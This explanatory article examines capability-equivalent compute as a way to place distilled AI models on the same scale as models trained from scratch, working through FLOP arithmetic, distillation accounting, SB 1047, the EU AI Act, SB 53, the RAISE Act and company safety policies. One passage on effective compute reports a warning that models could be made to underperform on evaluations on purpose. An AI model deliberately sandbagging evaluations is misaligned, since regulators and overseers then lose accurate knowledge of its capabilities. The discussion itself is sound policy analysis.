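# Capability-equivalent compute as a threshold measure for distilled models

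## What capability-equivalent compute measures

Capability-equivalent compute is an estimate of how much computation a developer would have needed to match an AI model's measured performance by training a model from scratch. Its main use is for distilled models, which learn from the outputs of another model and can perform far better than the size of their own training run suggests. Some AI laws impose extra duties only on models trained with more than a set amount of computation. A distilled model can fall well below that threshold and still perform like the models above it. Capability-equivalent compute is one proposal for comparing both kinds of model on the same scale.

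### Training compute and thresholds

The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations in a training process, so it measures an amount of work, not a speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP. Real runs take longer because chips in training usually reach only 20 to 60 percent of their top speed, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service.

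Someone who cannot see a developer's chip logs can work from the model's design instead:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that developers cut text into. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N is the number of active parameters. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. One multiplication and one addition happen when the model makes its prediction, and roughly four more operations happen when the training algorithm works out how to adjust the parameter. Erben and colleagues put the main training run of Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. With 405 billion parameters, that implies about 15.6 trillion tokens.

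More compute has meant better performance because it lowers a language model's loss. A model first learns by predicting the next token in a large body of text, and its loss is its average error at this task, measured in nats per token. Extra compute allows a larger model, which can hold more patterns, or more text, which contains more of them. Researchers who plot loss against compute find a smooth curve, called a scaling law, in which each tenfold increase in compute cuts the part of the loss that compute can reduce by about the same fraction. The part that no amount of compute can remove is called the irreducible loss. Lower loss has tended to come with better results on tasks such as answering questions and writing code, but the link is loose. Erben and colleagues note that compute predicts results pooled over many tasks passably but results on any single task poorly.

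A compute threshold uses this relation to filter models. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but a convenient one, since it combines model size and data in a single number that providers can estimate. Heim and Koessler would use it only as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. They also count it as a strength that developers cannot easily circumvent the measure, because a smaller training run generally yields a weaker model. That is true for a given architecture and training algorithm, but distillation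 changes what the model learns from.

### What distillation does to the count

In ordinary training, a model learns from the one token that actually came next at each point in a text, such as "tea" after "she poured the". In distillation, a model called the student learns from another model, the teacher. The teacher may give the student a probability for every possible next token, which might be high for "tea", lower for "coffee" and "milk", and close to zero for "gravel". Or the teacher may write whole answers for the student to imitate. Either way, the student gains from what the teacher learned from trillions of tokens of raw text, without repeating all of that training. Distillation is common among leading developers. A 2025 article by the research group Epoch AI and policy staff at Google DeepMind notes that Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

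A hypothetical student model has 20 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Its own training run took 6 × (2 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighth of the EU threshold. Its teacher has 400 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. On a broad set of tests, the student scores exactly as well as a third model, which a developer trained from scratch (from random starting weights, without deliberate use of another model's outputs) with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The third model exceeds the EU threshold but the student does not, even though their scores are identical.

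A regulator could try to fix this by counting more of the inputs. The narrowest count includes only the student's own training run, 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A wider count adds the compute used to produce the teacher's outputs, which is about 2 operations per teacher parameter per token, or 8 × 10^24 FLOP here. That brings the total to 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. The widest count also includes the teacher's training, for a total of 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

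Each of these has been defended or at least used. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) splits the compute used in distillation between the student's training and the teacher's output, and finds that the teacher's share is larger, as it is in the invented case. Erben and colleagues would count the compute a frozen teacher uses to supply probabilities, but not the compute used to train it. They would also exclude the compute used to generate synthetic text that other developers could reuse, though they acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data among the things to count. The total can then depend on whether the teacher supplied probabilities or text, which seems an odd basis for a legal duty. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) calls the omission of the teacher's training the "distillation loophole". The recommendations of the Frontier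 Model Forum, an industry body, permit this omission.

Adding up all the compute behind a student closes the loophole, but it can give a weak model a very large total. If the same teacher also trained a student with 100 million parameters, which could barely hold a conversation, the widest count would assign that student more than 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, twice as much as the from-scratch model in the example. If the teacher trains fifty students, somebody also has to decide whether to divide its compute among them or count all of it for each. Erben and colleagues point out that nobody has a reliable way to convert capability borrowed from another model into an amount of computation. Capability-equivalent compute is an attempt at that conversion, based on how well the student performs, not on the inputs to its training.

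### The definition

Choose a reference recipe: a fixed architecture, data source and training method, as of a stated date. Let S(C) be the average score that this recipe reaches with C FLOP of training from scratch, when the developer divides the compute between model size and data in the best way. If the student scores s, then

C_eq = min { C : S(C) ≥ s }

or in words, the capability-equivalent compute is the least training compute with which the reference recipe matches the student. (With loss as the measure, lower is better and the inequality turns round.) The equivalence ratio compares this with the training compute the student itself used:

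equivalence ratio = C_eq / C_student

The hypothetical student has a C_eq of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a ratio of 15 if the third model followed the reference recipe and no smaller run of that recipe would have done as well. A rule would compare C_eq with the threshold. The ratio measures how far the student's own compute count understates its performance.

The definition uses the least compute because a careless developer can reach any given score with a wastefully large run. This minimum may not exist. If the student's loss is below the recipe's irreducible loss, or the recipe has a fixed and limited stock of text, no amount of compute will bring a from-scratch model level with the student. The accurate entry is then "above the highest value the recipe can reach", which may be enough for a threshold. A high ratio does not prove distillation, because a student whose architecture improves on the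 reference recipe can have a ratio above 1 without any teacher.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) use almost the same definition for game-playing agents in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*. They needed a measure of performance that rises smoothly with compute, and game scores do not. In StarPilot, a shooting game, an agent needs real skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but little more skill to average 15 or 20. They therefore replaced the score with "intrinsic performance", the minimum compute needed to train a model of any size in a given family to the same score, averaged over random starting points. For the most efficient training runs, intrinsic performance therefore equals the compute used.

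*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that intrinsic performance cannot, by definition, show how performance grows with compute, and uses a rating derived from the Elo system in chess instead. The same limit applies to capability-equivalent compute for a distilled language model. A regulator can learn from a figure of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP which from-scratch models the student resembles, but has to find out separately whether models at that level are dangerous, as with any compute threshold.

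Erben and colleagues propose a closely related calculation for enforcement. A regulator could use scaling laws to estimate training compute from benchmark results, then investigate developers whose models perform too well for the compute they declare. This check would flag a distilled student even if its developer had reported every operation truthfully. Enforcement would treat the high estimate as a sign of under-reporting, whereas capability-equivalent compute uses the estimate itself as the measure.

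The definition must specify the performance measure, the reference recipe, the test conditions and the treatment of error before anyone can calculate C_eq.

The performance measure determines what the score s represents. Loss changes smoothly with compute but is far removed from what people do with a model. Tests of useful skills are closer to practice, but their scores can jump suddenly as models grow. The reference recipe determines how many FLOP correspond to a given score. Training methods improve, so a recipe from 2026 reaches that score with less compute than one from 2020 and gives the same student a lower figure. Test conditions include whether the model sees worked examples in the prompt, may reason step by step or may use tools, and when in its development it is tested. A student tested with help that the reference models did not get would receive too high a compute figure.

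C_eq is uncertain because S(C) is an average over runs that differ by chance and is usually read off a fitted curve. If the estimate of 1.8 × 10^25 is accurate to within a factor of two, C_eq could be anywhere from 0.9 × 10^25 to 3.6 × 10^25, a range that includes the threshold. The definition must then specify whether to compare the threshold with the central estimate or with one end of the range.

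Heim and Koessler considered several of these choices for effective compute, a related measure that adjusts training compute for gains in the efficiency of training methods. They found no agreement on which performance metric to use or when in a model's life to test it, and they found the rules on prompting unclear. They also warned that developers could make a model underperform on purpose, and that outsiders would struggle to check the result. In 2024 they advised keeping effective compute for companies' internal use and out of regulation for the time being. Their objections apply almost unchanged to capability-equivalent compute.

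### Earlier versions of the idea

The practice of holding performance fixed and measuring compute goes back at least to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). They measured how much compute later designs needed, when trained from scratch, to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. AlexNet scored 79.1 percent on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, where an answer counts as right if the correct label is among the model's top five guesses. By 2019, the compute needed to reach that score had fallen by a factor of 44. They fixed the score because gains in accuracy are hard to compare. Going from 94.99 to 99.99 percent is a far bigger achievement than going from 89 to 94, though both add five points, whereas a saving of compute means the same thing everywhere.

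Hernandez and Brown acknowledged that their result depended heavily on details. AlexNet had already reached 78.8 percent after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its developers had stopped there, the factor would have been 30 instead of 44. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly during training often raised a design's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful change in final accuracy. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* later objected that the result depends on the exact pair of benchmark and score, and that an easy target makes progress look smaller. The measurements varied this much even though the experimenters could train the models. For targets too expensive to train, Hernandez and Brown suggested extrapolating scaling laws to estimate how much an older method would have to be scaled up, and an estimate near 10^25 FLOP would often have to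 rely on such extrapolation.

The next step brought in learning from something other than the task itself. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained some models on Python code from scratch and others first on ordinary text and then on Python. They defined the "effective data transferred", D_T, as the extra Python that a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss. When Python was scarce it followed a simple formula,

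D_T = k × D_F^a × N^b

where D_F is the amount of Python the model did see, N its number of parameters, and k, a and b are fitted constants. For text to Python, a was 0.18 and b was 0.38, so a model ten times larger drew about 2.4 times as much effective data from the same reading. In one case, a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the transferred data came to roughly 1,000 times the real data.

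D_T measures data at a fixed model size, not compute, and Hernandez and colleagues tested only one target language, but two of their observations bear on distilled models. With a small fixed amount of Python data, models trained from scratch stopped improving however large they grew, while pre-trained models kept improving, so no equivalent compute exists in that case. With plentiful Python data, small pre-trained models ended up worse than those trained from scratch, so an equivalence ratio can in principle fall below 1. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) added the "transfer gap", which concerns the most that pre-training could contribute if its data were unlimited. The corresponding question for distillation is how much even a perfect teacher could improve a student, and the formula for text and code does not answer it.

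*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines the compute-equivalent gain, the version closest to the equivalence ratio. The measure is used to compare techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a calculator. A model trained as efficiently as possible with compute C reaches performance p* when the technique is added. The gain is C'/C, where C' is the estimated compute needed to reach p* without the technique. The paper includes learning from a teacher among the techniques and reports a gain of about 10 for it on a range of benchmarks.

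Compute-equivalent gain and the equivalence ratio agree when the student differs from the reference recipe only in having had a teacher. Other differences can make them diverge, because Davidson and colleagues compare a model with an unenhanced version from its own family, while the equivalence ratio compares it with a recipe fixed in advance. An unusually good architecture would therefore raise the equivalence ratio but not the compute-equivalent gain. A threshold should probably count that improvement, since its purpose is to track how well the model performs. Compute-equivalent gain is the cleaner measure of what distillation contributed.

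Their figures came from published results, not new experiments, and many are only lower bounds. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters and access to tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on several benchmarks. Since GPT-3 had used about 20 times the compute, they put the gain at more than 20-fold. That inference is safe only if GPT-3's training used compute efficiently, because a better-planned run might have matched Toolformer with less compute. The figures also vary enormously with the test, so a single equivalence ratio for a model depends on which test is chosen. For InstructGPT, a model trained with human feedback, the gain was over 3,900-fold at following instructions and over 130-fold on some other language tasks, but there was no gain on many others.

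### Reusing an older model and learning from a stronger one

Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023), by Matthew Barnett, examines the effect of using last year's model to speed up the training of this year's. One way to do this is kickstarting, in which the new model learns from the old one's outputs early in training. The researchers who introduced kickstarting reported that a new model could reach a baseline level in as little as a tenth of the usual training steps. Barnett defines "adjusted compute" as the compute that would be needed to train a model from scratch to the performance the real model reached with this help. Adjusted compute A divided by real compute C is, in effect, the equivalence ratio.

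His model has two lines. Compute budgets grow by a factor r each year, and each new model inherits a share α, between 0 and 1, of its predecessor's adjusted compute:

C_n = r × C_(n-1)

A_n = C_n + αA_(n-1)

The first model has no teacher, so A_1 = C_1. This example uses r = 4.2, the growth rate of budgets that Barnett used, and α = 1, the most favourable case for reuse. If the first run uses 1 unit of compute, the second uses 4.2 and has an adjusted compute of 4.2 + 1 = 5.2, so the ratio of adjusted compute to the run's own compute is 1.24. The third uses 17.64 and has an adjusted compute of 17.64 + 5.2 = 22.84, a ratio of 1.29. The ratio approaches r / (r − α), which is 4.2 / 3.2, or about 1.3. With α = 0.5, it approaches about 1.14.

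The gain is small because compute budgets grow so fast. Last year's run used less than a quarter of this year's compute, so even perfect inheritance adds little, and older runs add even less. When Barnett included algorithmic improvements, effective budgets grew 10.5-fold a year and the ceiling fell to 1.1. If budgets had grown only as fast as hardware efficiency, about 1.3-fold a year, the ceiling would have been about 4.1. He expected even less from the other way of reusing a model, continuing to train its weights with newer methods, because old weights come with an old architecture.

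The analysis so far concerns a new frontier model with an older, weaker teacher. The same arithmetic gives a very different result for the distilled models that cause problems for thresholds, which are small students of stronger teachers. In the hypothetical example, the student used 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and its teacher used 3.6 × 10^25, thirty times as much. One step of the recursion therefore gives a ratio of 1 + 30α. Perfect inheritance (α = 1) would give a ratio of 31, and the example's ratio of 15 corresponds to an α of about 0.47.

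Applying that α to another student would be a mistake. The recursion credits every student of a given teacher with the same inherited amount, including the 100-million-parameter student, which lacks the capacity to use it. Barnett allowed that α may change with a model's scale. For a small student, the practical way to find α is to measure the student's performance, find C_eq by comparison with models trained from scratch, and then work backwards to α, so α is no help in finding C_eq.

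## How laws and company policies have defined equivalent performance

A law that relies on equivalence must specify who compares the student with other models, and how. California lawmakers put an equivalence test in a bill in February 2024 but had removed it by June, before it applied to anyone. The EU has such a test in force, but its use depends largely on the European Commission deciding to apply it to a particular model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied their safety testing to effective compute, a measure similar to C_eq, and later moved to looser triggers.

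### The equivalence clause in SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most powerful models to check whether those models could help cause mass casualties or comparable harm, and to hold back any that posed an unreasonable risk. These duties applied only to a "covered model". The version Wiener introduced in February 2024 defined this as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or one that people could reasonably expect to perform similarly on benchmarks commonly used for leading models. Industry best practice and standard-setting bodies were to determine what counted as similar. The bill also covered a model that fell short on a particular benchmark but had similar general ability.

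The 20 March text of SB 1047 still contained the equivalence clause. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, lists the clause alongside the 10^26 compute figure. According to a footnote, the words "in 2024" had been left in by mistake during an earlier round of amendments, and Wiener had agreed to remove them from the paragraph with the compute figure.

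This looks like tidying up, but because training methods improve, the clause needed to say which year's 10^26-operation model was the benchmark.

Before the Senate passed the bill in May, the drafters moved the words "in 2024" from the compute test, where they made little sense, to the equivalence clause. That clause, now a separate paragraph, covered a model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to match or beat a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

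With that change, the clause specified a compute level, a year and a type of test (benchmarks of general performance), which are a fair part of what C_eq needs. It still did not specify the 2024 model's architecture or data, the test conditions, or how close "similar" had to be. A more awkward problem was that the comparison model might not have existed. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 18 June, still described the bill's targets as models so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist". A developer applying the clause would therefore have had to extrapolate the comparison model's performance from smaller models.

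The May wording also fitted distilled models badly. It covered a model if its developer had used enough compute to reasonably expect 2024-level performance. This works for a model that gains from better algorithms, since they raise the performance expected from the same compute. But the developer of a student trained with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP could have argued that nobody would expect such performance from so little compute, and that the student did well only because of its teacher. A regulator could have replied that a reasonable person takes the teacher into account. The March wording avoided this argument because it concerned performance alone.

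Both versions required developers to forecast a model's performance. Under the March text, they would have had to decide before training whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities, and certify the answer under penalty of perjury. They would therefore have needed to know by then whether the bill covered the model at all. Compute is easy to plan in advance, but equivalence depends on how well the student model performs after training, which a developer using a new teacher or distillation method may not be able to predict.

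The penalties also suited distilled models poorly. The California Senate Judiciary Committee puts the maximum penalty for a first violation at 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour. If a model trained from scratch cost $100 million, the maximum would be $10 million. A student that matched it with about an eightieth of the compute would cost roughly $1.2 million to train at the same prices, so its developer would risk about $120,000, or somewhat more if the cost of the teacher's outputs counted. An equivalence clause of this kind puts the student under the same duties but gives its developer much less reason to obey them.

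### The cost test that replaced it

The equivalence clause had been removed by the hearing on 18 June. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary, the definition covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations if the developer reasonably assessed that this compute cost over $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. From 2027, a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would set both compute thresholds, but only the legislature could change the $100 million threshold.

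These provisions did not cover an ordinary distilled student, even one that matched a covered model on every benchmark. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a trained model by exposing it to more data, which excludes a student that starts from random weights. Its separate category for derivatives of covered models included only copies of the original, with or without changes.

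The committee relied heavily on the cost figure to defend the bill. In its analysis, it complained of "misconception" and insisted that the requirements affect only models whose compute costs over $100 million, and that the bill creates no exorbitant costs for startups. The sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Three industry groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill.

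An equivalence clause makes that sort of reassurance hard to give. Nobody could have promised a startup in 2024 that the cheap model it would train in 2028 would not match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, when it very likely would match one. But a developer can check a dollar figure against an invoice. The case for the clause was that a model's danger comes from what it can do, and a student model's low training cost does not help anyone it harms. Both arguments are good, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether to cover cheap, capable models.

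The $100 million cost test also excludes larger and larger training runs as computing gets cheaper. An H100, a chip widely used for training, can perform 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours, which cost $100 million at $1.78 an hour. Below that price, a model could exceed 10^26 operations and still fall outside the law. By contrast, an equivalence clause fixed to 2024 would have covered cheaper and cheaper models over time.

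Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his main objections was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The spring version of the bill had partly addressed this, although specialised models would have been hard to identify with benchmarks of general performance.

### Equivalence in the EU AI Act

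The AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk by either of two routes. Article 51(1)(a) covers models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51(2), a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them. Article 51(1)(b) lets the European Commission decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In its published answers to common questions, the Commission describes this power as a provision for models that may pose systemic risk without reaching the compute threshold, a description that fits distilled models well.

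The Commission must take account of the criteria in Annex XIII when making such a decision. As reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, these include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the compute used for training, the types of input and output, benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, and the number of business and other users. The annex does not weight the criteria. A small student model would rank low on parameters and compute but high on benchmarks, and the Commission would have to decide which mattered more. It could use C_eq as evidence but is not required to.

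Designation would also hold the hypothetical student, with its C_eq of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, to a higher standard than the presumption sets for the from-scratch model with identical scores. The presumption's 10^25 figure stays fixed until somebody changes it, while the European Commission's guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as a standard that rises as the leading models improve. The presumption applies to the from-scratch model automatically, and its developer has to notify the Commission. To designate the student, the Commission has to show that it is equivalent to the most advanced models of the day, which it probably isn't if leading developers are training with at least ten times as much compute.

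The developer of the from-scratch model can try to rebut the presumption, and the guidelines allow it to use benchmark forecasts from scaling laws to show that the model is weaker than its compute suggests. C_eq relies on the same kind of evidence. A regulator who wants to show that a model is stronger than its compute suggests needs to use the designation procedure.

A student model could also fall under Article 51(1)(a) without a decision from anyone if it matched the most advanced models, and its developer would then have the full set of duties. But under the Commission's reading, only the compute threshold, or a sufficiently large modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities, triggers the duty to notify. The developer of a student below the threshold would have to recognise the equivalence itself and would not have to tell the Commission.

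Parts of the Act still apply to these students. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose from about 10^23 FLOP if it can generate language, images or video, so the developer of the hypothetical student, at 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, already has documentation and copyright duties. The systemic-risk class matters most for models whose weights are free to download. According to the European Commission, developers of such models can be exempt from much of the documentation, but they lose the exemption if the model enters the systemic-risk class.

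Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to track a fixed level of capability, because efficiency gains keep changing how much compute that level takes. They also warn that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened as developers rely more on reasoning at the time of use, synthetic data from other models and frequent updates. They still prefer training compute to the alternatives because regulators can estimate it before deployment, outsiders can check it and it tracks the developer's spending. C_eq is poorly suited to estimation before deployment, because nobody can test the student until it has been trained, and it has no fixed relation to spending. Outsiders could check C_eq more easily in one respect, since they need access to the model rather than the developer's logs.

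The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many rules for high-risk systems but did not change Articles 51 to 55 or Annex XIII, so the 10^25 presumption stands. It also restated the Commission's existing power under Article 51(3) to change the threshold or add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. The most direct way to write C_eq into EU law is for the Commission to use this power to add it as an indicator, which would not require reopening the Act.

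The system for doing this is new. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing that has since been updated, reports that as of October the Commission had not yet requested any technical standards for these models. The scientific panel took office in June. *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the European Commission's notice about the panel's 23 November meeting, lists evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control among the planned work but does not mention a designation.

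### How the Commission counts a distilled model's compute

Whether the presumption applies depends on which operations count toward the compute total. The annex to the guidelines sets a broad rule that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. It then addresses particular cases, several of which concern distillation.

Developers must count the compute a teacher uses to generate synthetic data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Publicly accessible synthetic data are exempt because a developer often can't tell public synthetic text from other public text. Discarded data count, so a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. If the student starts from existing weights, the compute used to train those weights also counts.

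The hypothetical student and its teacher show how far apart these rules can put similar models. The last row of the table assumes that the developer made the student by deleting parameters from the teacher, a technique called pruning, before distilling the teacher into it.

| How the developer made the student | Compute counted (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Random start, publicly accessible teacher outputs | 1.2 × 10^24 | No |
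| Random start, private outputs, all kept | 9.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Random start, private outputs, one in ten kept | 8.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Pruned from the teacher, private outputs, all kept | 4.5 × 10^25 | Yes |

If all four students score the same, their C_eq is identical, at 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while their counted compute varies by a factor of nearly 70. The Commission's counts do measure the compute it took to make each model, but they are a bad guide to how the models compare.

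The rule on public data also creates an odd incentive for a developer to publish its teacher's answers before training on them. The developer could then argue that the answers no longer count, and its total would fall from 9.2 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Few developers would do this just to stay under a threshold, because it would give their competitors an expensive data set. A developer that trains on somebody else's public data gets the lower figure without having to publish its own.

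A developer that buys outputs from another company's model may struggle to estimate the compute behind them, because compute per token depends on the teacher's active parameters, and companies often keep that number secret. The guidelines accept any estimation method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent, which is hard to achieve if the teacher might have 100 billion parameters or a trillion. Even with good information, a 30 percent error would put the student in the second row, estimated at 9.2 × 10^24, anywhere from 6.4 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25, a range that includes the threshold.

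Some students could also be covered through their teacher's classification. The guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of the same model's life, and they list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. If a company's student is only a later stage of its own teacher, the teacher's classification would apply to it regardless of its own compute. But a student that had its own large pre-training run, like the hypothetical one, looks more like a new model. The guidelines exclude the teacher's training compute even when teacher and student are the same model, which suggests that the Commission did not mean to cover every student this way. The guidelines don't resolve this and are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

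Erben and colleagues had also proposed counting everything by default and then allowing specific exclusions, which is close to the Commission's approach. They say much of their guidance came from limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies, because DeepSeek was the only company with reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

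In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a later bill by Wiener, which took effect in January 2026. It mainly requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The law defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It has no equivalence clause, and its compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model.

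For a student trained from random weights, the total would include only the compute for its own training run and perhaps, on a broad reading, the compute used to produce its training data. Even with both included, the hypothetical student's total is 9.2 × 10^24, less than a tenth of the threshold. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department could recommend an equivalence test, but the legislature would have to enact it.

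The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 took a more direct approach. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and any model made from such a model by "knowledge distillation" at a compute cost above $5 million. The bill defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model, or its outputs, in supervised learning to train a smaller model with similar or equivalent capabilities.

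This test mainly concerns a model's ancestry, but it also includes a small test of equivalence. The student is compared with its teacher, so the test needs no reference recipe or date. The price floor excludes tiny students of famous teachers. At the $1.78 an hour used above, $5 million buys about 5 × 10^24 operations. The text left open whether the cost of the teacher's outputs counted toward the floor. For a student as large as the hypothetical one, with a teacher big enough for the New York definition, the training run alone would cost $1.2 million, which is below the floor. Including the teacher's outputs would raise the total to $9.2 million or more, which is above it.

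The definition also did not specify how similar a student must be to its teacher, so a student that keeps 90 percent of its teacher's score on a broad set of tests might or might not qualify. A student trained through reinforcement learning, with the teacher grading its attempts, arguably falls outside the definition because that is not supervised learning. Unlike C_eq, the definition can be applied only if someone can show which model was the teacher, which is difficult when a developer has collected outputs from several models without permission.

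Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments to bring it closer to SB 53. The June wording is therefore a useful example of how a legislature can draft a distillation rule, but it may not reflect what New York now requires.

### Effective compute in company policies

Companies used a performance-related measure of compute before any legislature did, though only to decide when to run safety tests. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required new tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, used a twofold increase. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also called for tests after every three months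 of progress in fine-tuning.

If a developer doubles its training compute and better methods double what each operation achieves, effective compute rises fourfold. That is enough to trigger new tests at OpenAI and Anthropic but not at Google DeepMind. Each company measured the increase from its own last tested model, so nobody had to agree on a reference recipe, and errors mattered less than they would in a law. A company that estimated a threefold increase when the true figure was fivefold would test a little late.

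Distilled models were rarely a problem under these policies, because a student of a company's own teacher is usually weaker than the teacher, which the company has already tested. The policies were harder to apply when a student learned from another company's model and surpassed everything its own developer had made. Whether such a student triggered a test depended on how the developer estimated effective compute. An estimate based on performance would have included the teacher's contribution, but one based on the student's own training run and known gains in algorithms would have left it out.

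In October 2024, Anthropic revised its policy to rely more on measured performance. The policy required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable in automated tests in risky domains, defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute. It also required one after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. This was the closest of the company rules to C_eq because it converted test results into an amount of compute. However, Anthropic did the conversion itself and outsiders could not repeat it, an objection Heim and Koessler had raised that year.

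Companies have since replaced the multiples with less exact triggers. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's policy committed it to testing its most powerful models regularly. OpenAI's April 2025 version tied testing mainly to planned deployments, such as a new frontier model or an update with unexpectedly large gains. Anthropic reorganised its policy in February 2026 around risk reports every few months. These changes may have had nothing to do with distillation. The weakening link that Erben and colleagues describe is a more likely explanation, because a company that gets much of its progress from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can't easily tell when its effective compute has doubled. A company can also be vague about a trigger that only it applies, whereas a law that imposes duties on every developer has less room for vagueness.

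The table compares what each text fixes and what it leaves open.

| Text | Measure | Reference date | Who estimates | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | Similar performance on common benchmarks to a 10^26-operation model; closeness open | None once "in 2024" is removed | Developer, before training | Reasonable expectation |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | Similar or better general performance, given the compute used; closeness open | 2024 | Developer, before training | Reasonable expectation |
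| SB 1047, June 2024 | No equivalence test; compute and cost only | Cloud prices when training starts | Developer | Reasonable assessment of cost |
| AI Act, Article 51(2) | No equivalence test; 10^25 FLOP | None | Developer | Best judgement, within 30 percent; presumption open to rebuttal |
| AI Act, Article 51(1)(b) | Capabilities or impact equivalent to the most advanced models; Annex XIII criteria without weights | Moves with the leading models | Commission, sometimes after an alert from the scientific panel | Open |
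| SB 53 | No equivalence test; 10^26 operations | None | Developer | Open |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Distilled from a covered model, with similar capabilities and over $5 million of compute; closeness open | None; the teacher is the reference | Open | Open |
| Company policies, 2023–24 | Two-, four- or sixfold rise in effective compute | The company's last tested model | The company | The company's own judgement |

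## Choosing the performance measure

SB 1047 left the choice of benchmarks to industry practice, and Annex XIII of the AI Act mentions benchmarks without naming any. A rule based on C_eq must specify the performance measure, because the same student can match a large model on one test and a small one on another. A regulator could use loss on text the model has not seen, the score on a single benchmark, or an index that combines many benchmarks.

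### Loss on held-out text

Held-out text is text that the developer kept out of training. If the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of p, the loss at that step is −ln p, and the loss for the whole text is the average over all steps. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/4 would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39 nats per token. Perplexity expresses the same result on another scale:

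perplexity = e^loss

In this case the perplexity is 4, the same uncertainty as a choice between four equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss.

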